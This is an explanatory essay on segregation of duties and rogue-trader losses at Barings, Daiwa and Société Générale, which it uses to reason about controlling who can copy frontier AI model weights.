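# Segregation of duties in banking, rogue-trader losses, and control over who can move frontier AI model weights

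## What segregation of duties is

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry out a transaction and control the checks that would reveal it. The idea is older than banking and applies outside it. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, in *Segregation of Duties* (2025), says that no one employee should authorise a transaction, record it and also take custody of what it brings in. Whoever signs the cheques should not also reconcile the bank account, because that person could do something irregular and then cover it up.

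Banks particularly need segregation of duties in their trading rooms, where one employee can commit the firm to enormous sums. A rogue trader takes positions without authority and hides them from the employer. A position is whatever the trader has bought or sold and not yet closed out, so its value still moves with the market. Losses from rogue trading brought down the British merchant bank Barings in 1995, where one man controlled both the trading and the back office of a Singapore subsidiary, as the Reserve Bank of Australia recounted in *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Rogue trading later cost Société Générale and UBS billions, although both banks had separated the duties on the organisation chart.

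Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, face a control problem that looks similar. They must decide who may copy the files that make up a model and detect any copying done without permission. How much the banks' methods can help depends on how those methods work, and a single trade can illustrate most of them.

### The life of a futures trade

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The holder of a future on a share index gains or loses a set sum of cash for every point the index moves, and no shares change hands. Suppose a bank employs a trader called Weber, and each contract in his market is worth €10 a point.

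Weber's authority to trade is given in advance and in writing, so nobody approves his trades one by one. In its *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), the Federal Reserve tells the examiners who inspect US banks to look for documents that name the permissible products and counterparties, and for position limits from the board of directors. Weber's limit is 50 contracts. With the index at 5,000, he decides to buy 40, an exposure of €2 million, and he himself checks that this is within his limit. He enters the order, the exchange matches it with somebody's order to sell, and the bank has a binding contract. All of this usually takes seconds.

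Weber then records the instrument, amount, price, time and counterparty. In the 1990s he would often have written them on a ticket for the back office. If he types the trade into a computer instead, back-office staff verify the details before final acceptance. The time stamps on a trader's tickets should run in nearly the same order as their serial numbers, which makes it harder to add a ticket later. After that, Weber should take no part in processing the trade, except to check his positions against the records the back office keeps separately.

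A bank's front office consists of its traders and sales staff. The back office confirms, settles and records the trades. Many banks also have a middle office, which supports the traders and monitors risk and profit. Its duties vary from bank to bank, and the *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* treats it as a group of tasks that the back office would otherwise do.

The next step is confirmation, in which someone other than the trader agrees the trade's terms with the other party. When two banks deal directly, each sends a record of the terms to a department outside the other's trading room before any money moves. The process is shorter for futures because they go through a clearing house. *A Counterparty for Every Trade*, from Futures Fundamentals, describes the clearing house as the neutral counterparty between every buyer and seller. Weber's bank therefore relies on a statement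 from its clearing firm, the member of the clearing house that handles its trades, and never needs to hear from whoever sold him the contracts.

The clearing house protects itself by requiring margin, which is cash or other collateral. The bank first deposits, say, €4,000 a contract, or €160,000 for Weber's 40, and must then cover each day's losses. CME Group's *Clearing House Activities* describes how CME's own clearing house calculates the final margin requirements and exchanges them with its member firms at the end of every business day. If the index closes 30 points down, Weber's contracts have lost €12,000, and someone at the bank other than Weber must send the money.

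The last duty is reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same thing to find differences. For example, a back-office clerk compares the clearing firm's statement with the bank's own ledger. If the ledger shows 40 contracts and the statement shows 42, the difference is called a break, and someone must explain it. The Federal Reserve wants the clerk to be independent of whoever entered the trade, and a senior operations officer to regularly review a log of discrepancies. In an active trading operation, control staff also revalue the positions every day, using prices that did not come from the traders.

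### What a trader can hide

Suppose Weber then buys another 400 contracts without writing a ticket for them, and the index drops 200 points that afternoon. The 40 recorded contracts lose €80,000 and the 400 unrecorded ones lose €800,000.

Whether the bank finds out depends on what other jobs Weber has. If he has none, the clerk sees 440 contracts on the statement and 40 in the ledger, and the bank finds out the next morning. If Weber does the reconciliation himself, he can blame the mismatch on a clearing firm error that will be corrected the next day, and repeat that explanation daily. But the clearing firm still requires €880,000 for the day's losses and a further €1.6 million as the deposit on the extra contracts, and a colleague who releases payments ought to wonder why a position of 40 contracts costs so much. If Weber also controls the payments, nobody else at the bank routinely sees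 anything that contradicts his story.

The Federal Reserve's rule is therefore that people who execute trades should have no authority to sign confirmations, reconcile records, clear transactions or control margin payments.

Traders can also hide positions in direct deals between banks, and the *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* describes how. The trader agrees a contract, sends the confirmation to the other bank and destroys all the copies. When the other bank's confirmation reaches his desk, he destroys that too. To close the position, he writes a ticket for the original contract and submits it with the ticket for the offsetting one. The two cancel out, so the books never show the open position.

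According to the Federal Reserve, an independent department that received the incoming confirmation would uncover this immediately. That seems right for the fraud as described, but it assumes that a confirmation arrives, and arrives before the trader has had time to cancel or change the deal.

Under the guidance, someone independent should investigate if the two confirmations differ significantly, but the back office may ask the trader to resolve a small discrepancy, since he probably talks to the other side every day. This is a reasonable way to save time in a busy office, but it gives a dishonest trader a strong reason to make his discrepancies look small.

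### Before the act and after it

Weber's bank relies mostly on detective controls, which reveal an unauthorised act after it has happened, rather than preventive controls, which stop it beforehand. An order system that refuses a fifty-first contract is preventive. A limit that Weber checks for himself works only if he chooses to obey it. Confirmation and reconciliation are detective, because the bank already has a binding contract by the time the back office looks at it.

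Auditors recommend a different order of preference. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, writes rules for federal agencies, not banks, but the reasoning in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) is general. GAO says managers should consider preventive controls first, because these are generally the most cost-efficient and work well against fraud. If a manager would prefer a preventive control but cannot put one in place, GAO recommends compensating with stronger and faster detective controls. Speed matters because detection is more useful the sooner somebody corrects the problems it finds.

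Banks can tolerate so much after-the-fact checking because a hidden position usually takes time to cause its largest losses. Once a bank finds the position, it can close the position and stop the loss from growing, though the loss may already be ruinous.

Payments are different because money that has left may not come back, so banks commonly add a preventive check. Under two-person approval, one person requests an action and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. For example, one clerk prepares the margin payment and another releases it. This rule is also called maker-checker, four-eyes or two-party authorisation. GAO suggests that managers may require approval from several levels or units for riskier transactions.

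Two-person approval is narrower than segregation of duties, and it rests on less evidence than people tend to suppose. The clerk who reconciles Weber's trades compares two records from different sources, only one of which Weber wrote. Someone who approves a request may have only the information the requester supplied. If she cannot check it against anything else, her signature adds little information.

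Both arrangements fail if the people involved collude. For this reason, GAO says segregation reduces the risk that managers will override controls but cannot absolutely prevent it. Segregation also requires enough people to keep the duties apart. When an office is too small, such as two people with four duties, GAO asks for alternative controls.

### The three lines of defence

Large banks arrange their checks in what the industry calls three lines of defence. The first line is the business itself and the operations staff who process its trades, who together take the risks and carry out the earliest checks on them. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits and rules and monitor whether the business keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the daily work and tests whether everyone else's controls are effective. Any department whose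 job is to check the business, whichever line it belongs to, is a control function.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the French bank's internal report on its own rogue trader, describes one such system in detail. An operations division, made up of the middle and back offices, processed the trades and performed the first level of controls. Its chain of command was separate from the front office's. A risk division compared market positions with their limits, an accounting and finance division produced the financial statements, and a professional-ethics department handled compliance. The bank's General Inspection department, which was outside the trading business, investigated all of these functions and produced the report.

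The job descriptions separated duties less clearly than the plan did. A middle-office agent at Société Générale reported to a different division from the traders, but he helped them with their daily administration, including recording trades, and also carried out first-line controls on the size of their positions and earnings.

### Model weights, and what it means to move them

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the software that runs them make up the model, and a developer stores the weights in ordinary files. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive.

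A copy of the files works exactly as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge. They can also train it further, which may remove restrictions that the developer built in. Encryption protects the files only as long as no unauthorized person has the key.

The term "moving" weights is therefore a little misleading, because it means copying them out of a protected system or from one system to another, and the original stays where it was. Staff have ordinary reasons to do this. The computers that trained a model may not be the ones that serve it to customers, and a research team may need the model on its own machine. A ban on moving weights would stop the business, much as a ban on trading would stop Weber's.

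Copying model weights differs from Weber's trade of 400 contracts, which had another party who kept a record of it and expected payment. Someone who copies a file owes no margin, and no clearing firm sends the developer a statement of how many copies exist. A stock-take of the developer's own files would find nothing missing. The developer can compare the copies it approved with the transfers its systems logged, but both records are its own, and an employee who controls the logs may be able to falsify them. GAO lists the rights to create, read, edit and delete a file as separate permissions that a manager can grant. For a bank's ledger, the right to read is the least risky of these, but anyone who can read a whole file of weights can generally copy it.

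A bank can close a hidden position the same week it discovers it, but a developer may have no way to retrieve a copy of its model weights from a stranger's server. This favours controls that act before a copy exists, which are the ones trading rooms use least. The rogue-trader cases are useful evidence about which of the banks' controls can govern the copying of a file, because in each case somebody was trying to get round the controls and investigators recorded how he did it.

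## Barings and Daiwa: one employee trading and keeping the records

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of the London bank, in 1992. As general manager he also ran its back office. Shale reported in the magazine *Euromoney* that Leeson had installed the back-office system himself and had recruited the floor traders and the settlement staff. Leeson recalled in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank* that the back-office staff would do anything he asked.

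The Board of Banking Supervision conducted the official inquiry and published its findings in the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that Leeson's concealment began almost as soon as he took up the job, according to Hansard (1995), the record of British parliamentary debates.

### The trade Barings had authorised

Futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded both in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange. Sometimes the two prices differed for a while. Barings allowed Leeson to buy futures on the exchange where they were cheaper, sell the same amount on the other, and reverse both trades when the prices converged. Barings called this form of arbitrage "switching".

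A SIMEX contract was worth ¥500 a point and an Osaka contract ¥1,000. Suppose Leeson bought two contracts on SIMEX at 19,000 and sold one in Osaka at 19,020. If the two prices then converged, he would make 20 points at ¥1,000 a point, or ¥20,000, whether the index had risen or fallen. Barings' managers therefore thought the business carried little risk. They also let Leeson execute orders for clients, but he had no authority to hold an unmatched position or to sell options.

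Nick Leeson both traded for Barings and kept the records of his trades. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry at length, compares the positions managers believed Barings held with its real ones. On 24 February 1995, managers thought Barings had sold 30,112 Nikkei contracts on SIMEX, which would have offset what it had bought in Osaka. Excluding trades in which Barings was both buyer and seller, it had actually bought 21,928 contracts on SIMEX, so its positions on both exchanges were bets that Japanese shares would rise.

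### Account 88888

Leeson kept his unauthorised trades in account 88888, which he opened in July 1992. The subsidiary's own system listed it as an error account, which futures firms use to hold trades they cannot reconcile immediately. Normally a compliance officer investigates each of these trades and senior staff receive a report. Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove 88888 from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London. SIMEX's records listed the account as a client's. Leeson had staff shred one copy of the account's statements and bring him the other, according to confidential documents prepared for the failed bank's administrators and reported in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995).

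Besides hiding the account, Leeson had to make the authorised arbitrage look profitable, which he did with cross-trades. In a cross-trade, one firm acts as both buyer and seller on the exchange floor, for two different accounts. SIMEX allowed this if the firm first called out the price three times and no other member took it.

On 20 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 6,984 contracts at 18,950 from the account that held the Nikkei arbitrage. Leeson would have the settlement staff break such a deal into several smaller trades and enter them in the settlement software at different prices. The entries for this one averaged 19,019. The extra 69 points, at ¥500 a point on each contract, gave the arbitrage account a profit of about ¥240 million and 88888 a matching loss, so Barings as a whole gained nothing.

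The smaller trades still added up to 6,984 contracts, so a clerk could have found the change only by comparing prices. Five deals of this kind between 20 and 26 January moved a net ¥2.2 billion of apparent profit into the arbitrage account. Leeson also entered some trades that never took place on the floor.

*Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's figures for what he reported and what he really made:

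| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, to 27 February | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

### The money from London

Leeson could alter Barings' records but he still had to pay margin to SIMEX, and the subsidiary got most of that money from London.

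The Independent reported that Leeson offset the positions in 88888 against opposite ones in the arbitrage account, so that SIMEX's margin program calculated a smaller deposit. His requests to London for money still grew. At the end of 1994 the London and Tokyo offices had advanced $354 million to Singapore, and over the next two months they sent another $835 million. Gleeson and Eisenhammer put the total at £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital.

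Barings in London sent the money without checking the requests against any known trading position. Managers seem generally to have believed they were lending it to clients to pay margin. As Clarke told the Commons, that would have meant lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral.

At the end of 1994, the hidden losses exceeded £200 million, but Barings' draft accounts for the year showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that the group might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then, because it had capital of about £350 million.

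By then Leeson had also sold tens of thousands of options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and the seller collects a fee for taking the other side. Leeson sold options to buy and options to sell together, which pays well if the index stays near the fixed price and loses heavily if it moves far in either direction. Most of his fixed prices were between 18,500 and 20,000.

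On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and Japanese shares began to fall. Three days later Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts, and on the following Monday the index dropped 1,000 points. He kept buying, perhaps to hold the market up, and by 22 February account 88888 held more than 60,000 contracts. Barings went into administration on 26 February. The losses had reached £827 million by the next day, and closing out the positions brought them to £927 million, about a quarter of which came on a single day.

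### What a separate back office would have found

In July 1992, an independent settlement clerk would have had reason to question a client account in SIMEX's records, because the clerk would have been unable to find the client. The inquiry's figures imply that Leeson had lost only about £2 million by the end of that year.

The same clerk could have found the altered cross-trades as they happened by comparing the prices on SIMEX's records with those in the settlement software. Someone independent would also have had to prepare the margin requests from real positions. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, discovered that the breakdown in the Singapore requests was meaningless, because the local clerk knew the total the subsidiary needed that day and made up figures to match it.

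Barings had a chance to separate the duties in August 1994, when its internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and described Leeson's two roles as "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off both the SIMEX and the bank reconciliations. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up all four immediately, but he never gave up any of them. When the auditors asked for an experienced person to run the back office, senior managers replied that there was too little work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

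The auditors did not discover the fraud, but they identified what made it possible. If another person had taken over the SIMEX reconciliation that month, they could have found the loss when it was probably between £23 million, its size at the end of 1993, and £208 million, its size at the end of 1994. Barings had enough capital to absorb either amount.

### Warnings anyone could have followed up

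People outside Leeson's back office could also see signs of trouble, most obviously the profit. Arbitrage between two open exchanges should earn small amounts, because competitors can see the same price gap and close it. Yet at one point Barings' managers believed that Leeson's arbitrage produced over 60 per cent of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue. Better-capitalised rivals were not making such profits from the same trade. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he found the earnings "pleasantly surprising".

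Davis (1995), in *Barings brought down by old-style approach*, argued that pay helps explain why nobody at Barings asked questions. The bank distributed half its profits as bonuses, and recognising Leeson's losses would have cut its 1994 profit before bonuses and tax from £204.8 million to £19.8 million. Nobody at the top stood to gain from looking closely at Singapore, although this explanation relies on an inference about motive, which is hard to prove.

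Leeson's requests for funding were a second warning. A real arbitrage of that size would also have needed large deposits at two exchanges, which the Reserve Bank of Australia thought helped explain why managers were not alarmed. But gains on one exchange should have roughly covered losses on the other, and *Not Just One Man* points out that London could have run SIMEX's margin calculation itself and seen that Leeson was asking for too much.

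Some staff noticed that the requests looked wrong, but the payments continued. From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum in dollars, split equally between clients' positions and the bank's own, though real positions would rarely require identical amounts. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures but put them down to poor bookkeeping. Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements in London, recalled joking with colleagues about sending somebody's mother to run the department because Leeson was so busy.

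SIMEX wrote on 11 January 1995 to complain of a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888 and to ask for a written explanation. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy of the letter to the operational heads in London. Later that month the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, also asked about Barings' positions. Managers were not worried because they assumed the trades were matched.

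London had some data on account 88888 because the consultant had removed it from the daily reports but not from the margin file. Nobody analysed the data. The outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, said the subsidiary's controls were satisfactory in 1994, when Leeson was in charge of both the trading and the back office.

Barings' reporting lines made it easy for each manager to leave the supervision of Leeson to someone else. He answered to local managers in Singapore for administration and to product heads elsewhere for trading. Jones thought his role was only administrative. James Bax, the regional manager, thought Leeson reported to London. Mary Walz in London said she believed Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised the day's trading, while Gueler said their superior had told him that London would do it.

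### What the inquiry concluded

The Board of Banking Supervision blamed Leeson's unauthorised trading and a virtually total failure of Barings' controls and management. It did not blame the complexity of futures. The Reserve Bank of Australia summarised the inquiry's five lessons for managers:

- Managers must fully understand the businesses they run.
- A firm must establish who is responsible for each business activity, and tell everyone concerned.
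- Clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system.
- Every business activity needs relevant internal controls, including independent risk management.
- Top management and the audit committee must make sure that somebody quickly fixes the significant weaknesses that auditors or others identify.

The inquiry's account of how the money went missing is much firmer than any account of why Leeson did it. He declined to cooperate, and his solicitors called the inquiry's conclusions inaccurate in various respects without giving details. Legal obstacles in Singapore kept some documents from the investigators, so they could not determine his motives or whether he had acted alone.

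### Daiwa Bank in New York

Less than seven months after Barings failed, Daiwa Bank of Osaka told US regulators about a loss of similar size that had taken far longer to build up. The Federal Reserve (1995) put the loss at about $1.1 billion over 11 years in its notice of charges. Helfer (1995), then chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, gave the same figure for the New York branch in her Senate testimony, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*.

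The trader, Toshihide Iguchi, joined the branch as an administrative clerk in 1976 and volunteered to trade in 1984 (*Daiwa Bank Time-Line*). According to his confession, he ran the branch's trading in US Treasury securities and also headed its custody department, which looked after securities belonging to the bank and its customers. The allegations in the Federal Reserve's notice rest largely on this confession, but Iguchi also pleaded guilty to federal fraud and embezzlement charges in October 1995 (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

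When his secret trades lost money, Iguchi covered the loss by selling securities that Daiwa kept in custody at another New York bank, Bankers Trust. Bankers Trust's statements would then show fewer securities than Daiwa's own ledger, so Iguchi forged the statements to match the ledger, and anyone at Daiwa who compared the two found that they agreed.

Leeson had to ask London for cash, and someone there could have refused any of his requests. Iguchi could take what he needed from the securities he was guarding, which is probably one reason his fraud lasted more than four times as long as Leeson's.

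Regulators had criticised the branch's controls in November 1992 and again in November 1993, after which Iguchi and other officials led them to believe that he no longer ran both trading and custody. The Federal Reserve alleged that the reporting lines never changed. According to Helfer, the branch's senior managers had given written notice that they had separated custody from trading, but had not done so. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, conceded that examiners had missed some clues. The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported that the examiners had told Daiwa to end the dual role but had not focused on whether it was hiding misuse of customers' funds.

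Iguchi confessed to Daiwa's president in a letter that arrived on 24 July 1995. Senior managers then hid the loss from US authorities for almost two months and directed further transactions to keep it hidden. Daiwa also disclosed that its New York trust company had lost about $97 million from trading between 1984 and 1987. Managers had concealed that loss through offshore companies. Regulators ended all of Daiwa's banking operations in the United States, and the bank later pleaded guilty to 16 criminal charges and paid a $340 million fine.

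When Daiwa's shareholders sued its directors, the Osaka district court reached a different view of the cause, which Yamada summarises in *The Daiwa Bank Case (1999)*. The court found that the New York branch already had rules separating its front and back offices by June 1984, when Iguchi's illegal trading began, and it could not find that the branch's system for separating duties was inadequate. It did condemn the way Daiwa checked the securities. Internal inspectors and outside accountants examined the branch regularly, but they obtained the Bankers Trust statements through Daiwa's custody department when they should have asked Bankers Trust directly.

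The court's finding does not clear the branch of the Federal Reserve's charge. The judges said that Iguchi's methods were not clearly understood, so the finding partly reflects what the shareholders could not prove, and a branch can ignore good rules. GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1997) listed poor segregation of duties between trading and electronic transfers of funds among the weaknesses that let Iguchi hide his trades. But the judgment also identifies a weakness that an organisation chart would not show, which is that inspectors who were independent of Iguchi relied on a document that was not independent of him.

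### Would separation alone have saved Barings?

Separation would very probably have exposed account 88888 if the new clerk had received SIMEX's statements directly and checked prices as well as quantities. It is less certain that Barings would have acted on the clerk's findings. Granger and Hawes, who did not work for Leeson, saw that the requests made no sense, but their colleagues kept paying. A settlement clerk in Singapore might have reported the discrepancy to Jones, who had already handed SIMEX's complaint to Leeson to answer. Floor traders in the Singapore office also knew that much of the arbitrage profit was fictitious, according to Gleeson and Eisenhammer, and the bank still failed.

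Separation would probably still have saved Barings if it had come early. The people in London had ambiguous evidence, and poor bookkeeping or lending to clients could explain most of it. The clerk would have seen an account with a large position, mounting losses and no client, which would have been much harder to explain away. In 1992 or 1993 the sums were also small enough that a manager could report them without admitting to a disaster. By the start of 1995, separation could have worked only if somebody had also been willing to stop sending money.

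In early February the losses were not yet large enough to break the bank, so there was still time to act. Hawes decided to visit Singapore on 6 February, and at about the same time Bax accepted that Leeson should no longer have sole charge of settlements. Most of the losses that ruined Barings came in the last two weeks of the month, while London was still paying the margin.

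## Société Générale: duties separated on paper but not in the software

Unlike Barings, Société Générale had a separate back office, but it still lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 through one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. He did not settle his own trades or reconcile his own accounts, but he knew how his colleagues did it. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, which tried him, recorded in its *Jugement* (2010) that he joined the bank's middle office in 2000, later became a trading assistant, and started trading in January 2005.

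Most of the detail about his methods comes from *Mission Green*, which the bank's own inspectors finished in May 2008. An interim version had appeared in February, attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The committee hired the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers to review the inspectors' work.

Kerviel's desk sold turbo warrants, which are options that lapse if a share price or index reaches a set level. He quoted prices for them and used futures to offset the risk. From July 2007 he also traded turbo warrants issued by rival banks. Neither activity should have left the bank with much to gain or lose from a move in the market. But Kerviel used index futures, mostly on the German DAX, to bet on the market's direction.

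### Real trades hidden behind false ones

Kerviel left his real futures in the bank's records and added false trades that appeared to offset them, whereas Leeson had kept his real trades out of the accounts that London looked at. Because Kerviel's futures were genuine, the clearing firm's figures usually matched the bank's own when back-office staff compared them. The same check would have exposed Leeson's account 88888, but it revealed very little about Kerviel.

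His most common method was to enter a fictitious trade and cancel it later. If he had sold €1 billion of DAX futures, for example, he would enter a fictitious purchase of about the same size in Eliot, the front-office system, which would then show almost no exposure. If the index fell, the real futures gained and the fictitious purchase lost about the same amount, so Eliot showed almost no profit either. Société Générale's inspectors counted 947 of these trades. They searched for cancelled trades with suspicious amounts, assets and counterparties, so the count may include a few typing errors and miss some fictitious trades.

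An imaginary position could offset a real one only while the real one was open. Once Kerviel closed a position, its profit was fixed, and he needed a fixed loss to set against it. He created one by entering a purchase and a sale of the same shares at different false prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld at €63 and selling them at €53. The two trades left no position but produced a fictitious loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors found 115 transactions of this type.

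At least nine times, a provision, which is an adjustment to the value calculated by the front-office system, hid Kerviel's profit. Trading assistants used provisions to correct biases in the pricing models, usually for tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, but the nine that hid Kerviel's profits ranged from €63 million to almost €1.5 billion. Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month, and most of these had gone by then. One remained in place overnight on 31 July 2007, but the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris noted that the bank did not run its month-end controls in July or January.

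### Cancelling before confirmation

A false trade ought to fail at confirmation, because the other party never agreed to it. Kerviel avoided this by choosing trades that nobody would confirm for some time, cancelling them before the check, and entering new ones in their place. Three features gave him the time he needed:

- Eliot accepted placeholders such as "pending" when the real counterparty was not yet in the client database. A trade with a placeholder counted in the risk calculations but did not pass into the back-office systems. Of the 947 fictitious trades, 620 were futures with a "pending" or blank counterparty.
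- The bank did not confirm trades with ClickOptions, a subsidiary that it wholly owned. It reconciled the two companies' positions only once a month.
- Banks normally confirm a trade with a deferred start only a few days before payment or delivery is due. Kerviel could enter one of these trades and have weeks in which to cancel it.

If somebody asked about a trade sooner than he expected, Kerviel could cancel or alter it immediately. A clerk whose task was to clear a discrepancy would then consider the problem solved. He also supported his explanations with forged emails on seven occasions.

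### What the risk limit measured

According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the risk division checked the desk against its limit each day by adding together the size of its net position in each underlying share or index, regardless of whether that position was long or short. The limit was €75 million until 12 January 2007 and €125 million afterwards. No limit applied to the size of the positions before netting.

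At the end of June 2007, Kerviel had really sold about €28 billion of index futures. If all of these were on one index and he had entered €27.95 billion of fictitious purchases against them, his net position would have been €50 million, well within the limit. A gross measure, which adds purchases and sales together, would have shown almost €56 billion.

Netting is reasonable when both sides are real, because a gain on one then offsets a loss on the other. The bank netted futures, which a clearing house guaranteed, against trades that no outside party had agreed to.

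Monitoring gross positions is also difficult, because an arbitrage desk may properly hold very large offsetting positions to earn small margins. A single gross limit for every trader would either be too high to be useful or obstruct ordinary business. Comparing the gross figure with the trader's job would have been more useful. Between July and December 2007, the desk's legitimate trading in rivals' turbo warrants involved €916 million in total, so positions of €30 billion clearly belonged to some other activity.

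### The path to €49 billion

Kerviel's hidden positions began small, as Société Générale's inspectors reconstructed them:

| Date | Hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million in Allianz shares |
| August 2006 | About €140 million in shares |
| 24 January 2007 | About €850 million of DAX futures sold |
| End of March 2007 | About €5.6 billion of DAX futures sold |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion of DAX futures sold |
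| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion of index futures sold |
| 31 December 2007 | No index futures |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion of index futures bought |

In 2007 he bet that shares would fall. He closed the first large position in August, then built a second from September and closed it by the end of the year. Together they earned €1.5 billion, which he had to hide because his official earnings for the year were only €43 million.

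In January 2008 Kerviel switched from selling futures to buying them, and bought €49 billion worth in less than three weeks. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. His hidden profit from the previous year reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion.

The inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but he used part of the hidden profit to improve his reported results. Of the €25 million he declared from trading on the bank's own account in 2007, his authorised trading could explain only about €3 million. According to Société Générale's interim findings, his bonus for 2006 was €60,000, and he asked for €600,000 for 2007 but obtained half.

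### How the bank found him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight fictitious forwards, which are like futures but agreed directly between two parties. They had a combined face value of €80 billion and a paper loss of €1.47 billion. The counterparty was ClickOptions, so the bank's daily report on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side fails to pay, showed nothing.

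On 2 January Kerviel arranged to replace ClickOptions with Baader, a small German broker, probably to avoid the reconciliation between the bank and its subsidiary. But Baader was an outside firm, and on 7 January the daily calculation showed an enormous exposure to it. A colleague asked Kerviel for an explanation and later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the forwards on 9 January, and the next day a €1.5 billion provision replaced them. The staff who monitored counterparty risk considered the matter closed.

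On the morning of 8 January, the accounting division had already received a file listing the eight trades. It used the file to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks, and on 15 January the result for Baader was far too high. The accountants kept asking questions even though the trades no longer existed. Kerviel told them on 17 January that the true counterparty was Deutsche Bank, and the next day he supplied forged emails from both firms.

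On 18 January a manager suggested calling a contact at Deutsche Bank the next day. According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the contact said he had made none of the trades. The call was in effect the confirmation that Kerviel had been avoiding since 2005. He could cancel a trade in Eliot, but he could not remove it from a file that another department already held or control what Deutsche Bank told his manager.

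### Seventy-four alerts

Control staff had questioned Kerviel's trades many times before January 2008. Société Générale's inspectors counted an alert whenever an email exchange about his trades involved a control function and revealed an anomaly. The list in their final report adds up to 74 alerts. The inspectors linked 39 of these directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other 10. Press counts vary, perhaps partly because the list in the February version of the report adds up to 75.

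The total should not be read as 74 separate chances to catch him, since some alerts were follow-up questions about the same anomaly. The 39 direct ones are still remarkable:

- One middle-office employee found trades with a "pending" counterparty in Kerviel's portfolios twice in January 2007, twice in February, and again in April and October.
- Another employee noticed a trade that was due to mature on a Saturday.
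- Staff who reconciled the bank's earnings with those of ClickOptions found a discrepancy of €7 million in January 2007 and one of €242 million in May. In June they found two more, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion.
- In July someone noticed a trade that Kerviel had entered before the system saved the day's data and cancelled before it reached the back office. It had changed his earnings by €250 million.

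Most of these employees did what their procedures required. The inspectors found only three lapses, one in operations and two in the team that investigated breaches of counterparty limits. The staff who found the ClickOptions discrepancies asked the operations division for an explanation, as they were supposed to, and accepted the answer that someone had entered the wrong counterparty. They did not tell their superiors, even when the sums exceeded €1 billion, because no procedure required it.

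Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades so that he would not keep dealing with the same people. Each department saw a few odd entries, and nobody had the job of putting them together.

The bank lacked the checks that would probably have caught Kerviel. It had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, trades with deferred start dates, placeholder counterparties, positions with a high face value, or provisions during the month. A regular review of cancelled trades would have been particularly hard for Kerviel to evade, because each trade he cancelled to avoid a confirmation would have given the reviewer another entry to question.

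Such a review would have needed both a new report and someone independent of the trader to demand evidence from outside the bank. Staff had already noticed the cancellations but accepted poor explanations for them.

### The provisions and the trading assistant

In principle, only trading assistants could enter provisions, but the software did not stop traders from doing so, which meant a trader could change the valuation of his own trades. Kerviel could also cancel a trade without anyone else's agreement.

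Correcting the permissions would not have been enough. Société Générale's records show that seven of the nine provisions were entered under the identifier of Kerviel's trading assistant, who was entitled to enter them. The assistant was a middle-office agent, so he was also supposed to check Kerviel on behalf of the operations division. Restricting provisions to assistants protects a bank only if they ask what each provision is for and refuse to enter it when the answer is inadequate.

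The evidence about what the assistant knew is suggestive but incomplete. In February 2008 the inspectors had found no sign of collusion, but by May they had found several. The assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email with a valuation of Kerviel's trading, €1,464,129,513, in the subject line. The inspectors later calculated a similar profit, €1,487 million, and thought the assistant could not have reached his figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

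On the other hand, recording a trader's entries was part of the assistant's job. When the middle office asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, which is consistent with either collusion or misplaced trust. The inspectors could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and they left the question of collusion to the courts.

The bank dismissed Kerviel's assistant in May 2008 for "professional misconduct", according to the assistant's lawyer (*French bank fires Kerviel assistant*, Los Angeles Times, 2008). Kerviel was the only defendant at the criminal trial, so the court gave no verdict on the assistant.

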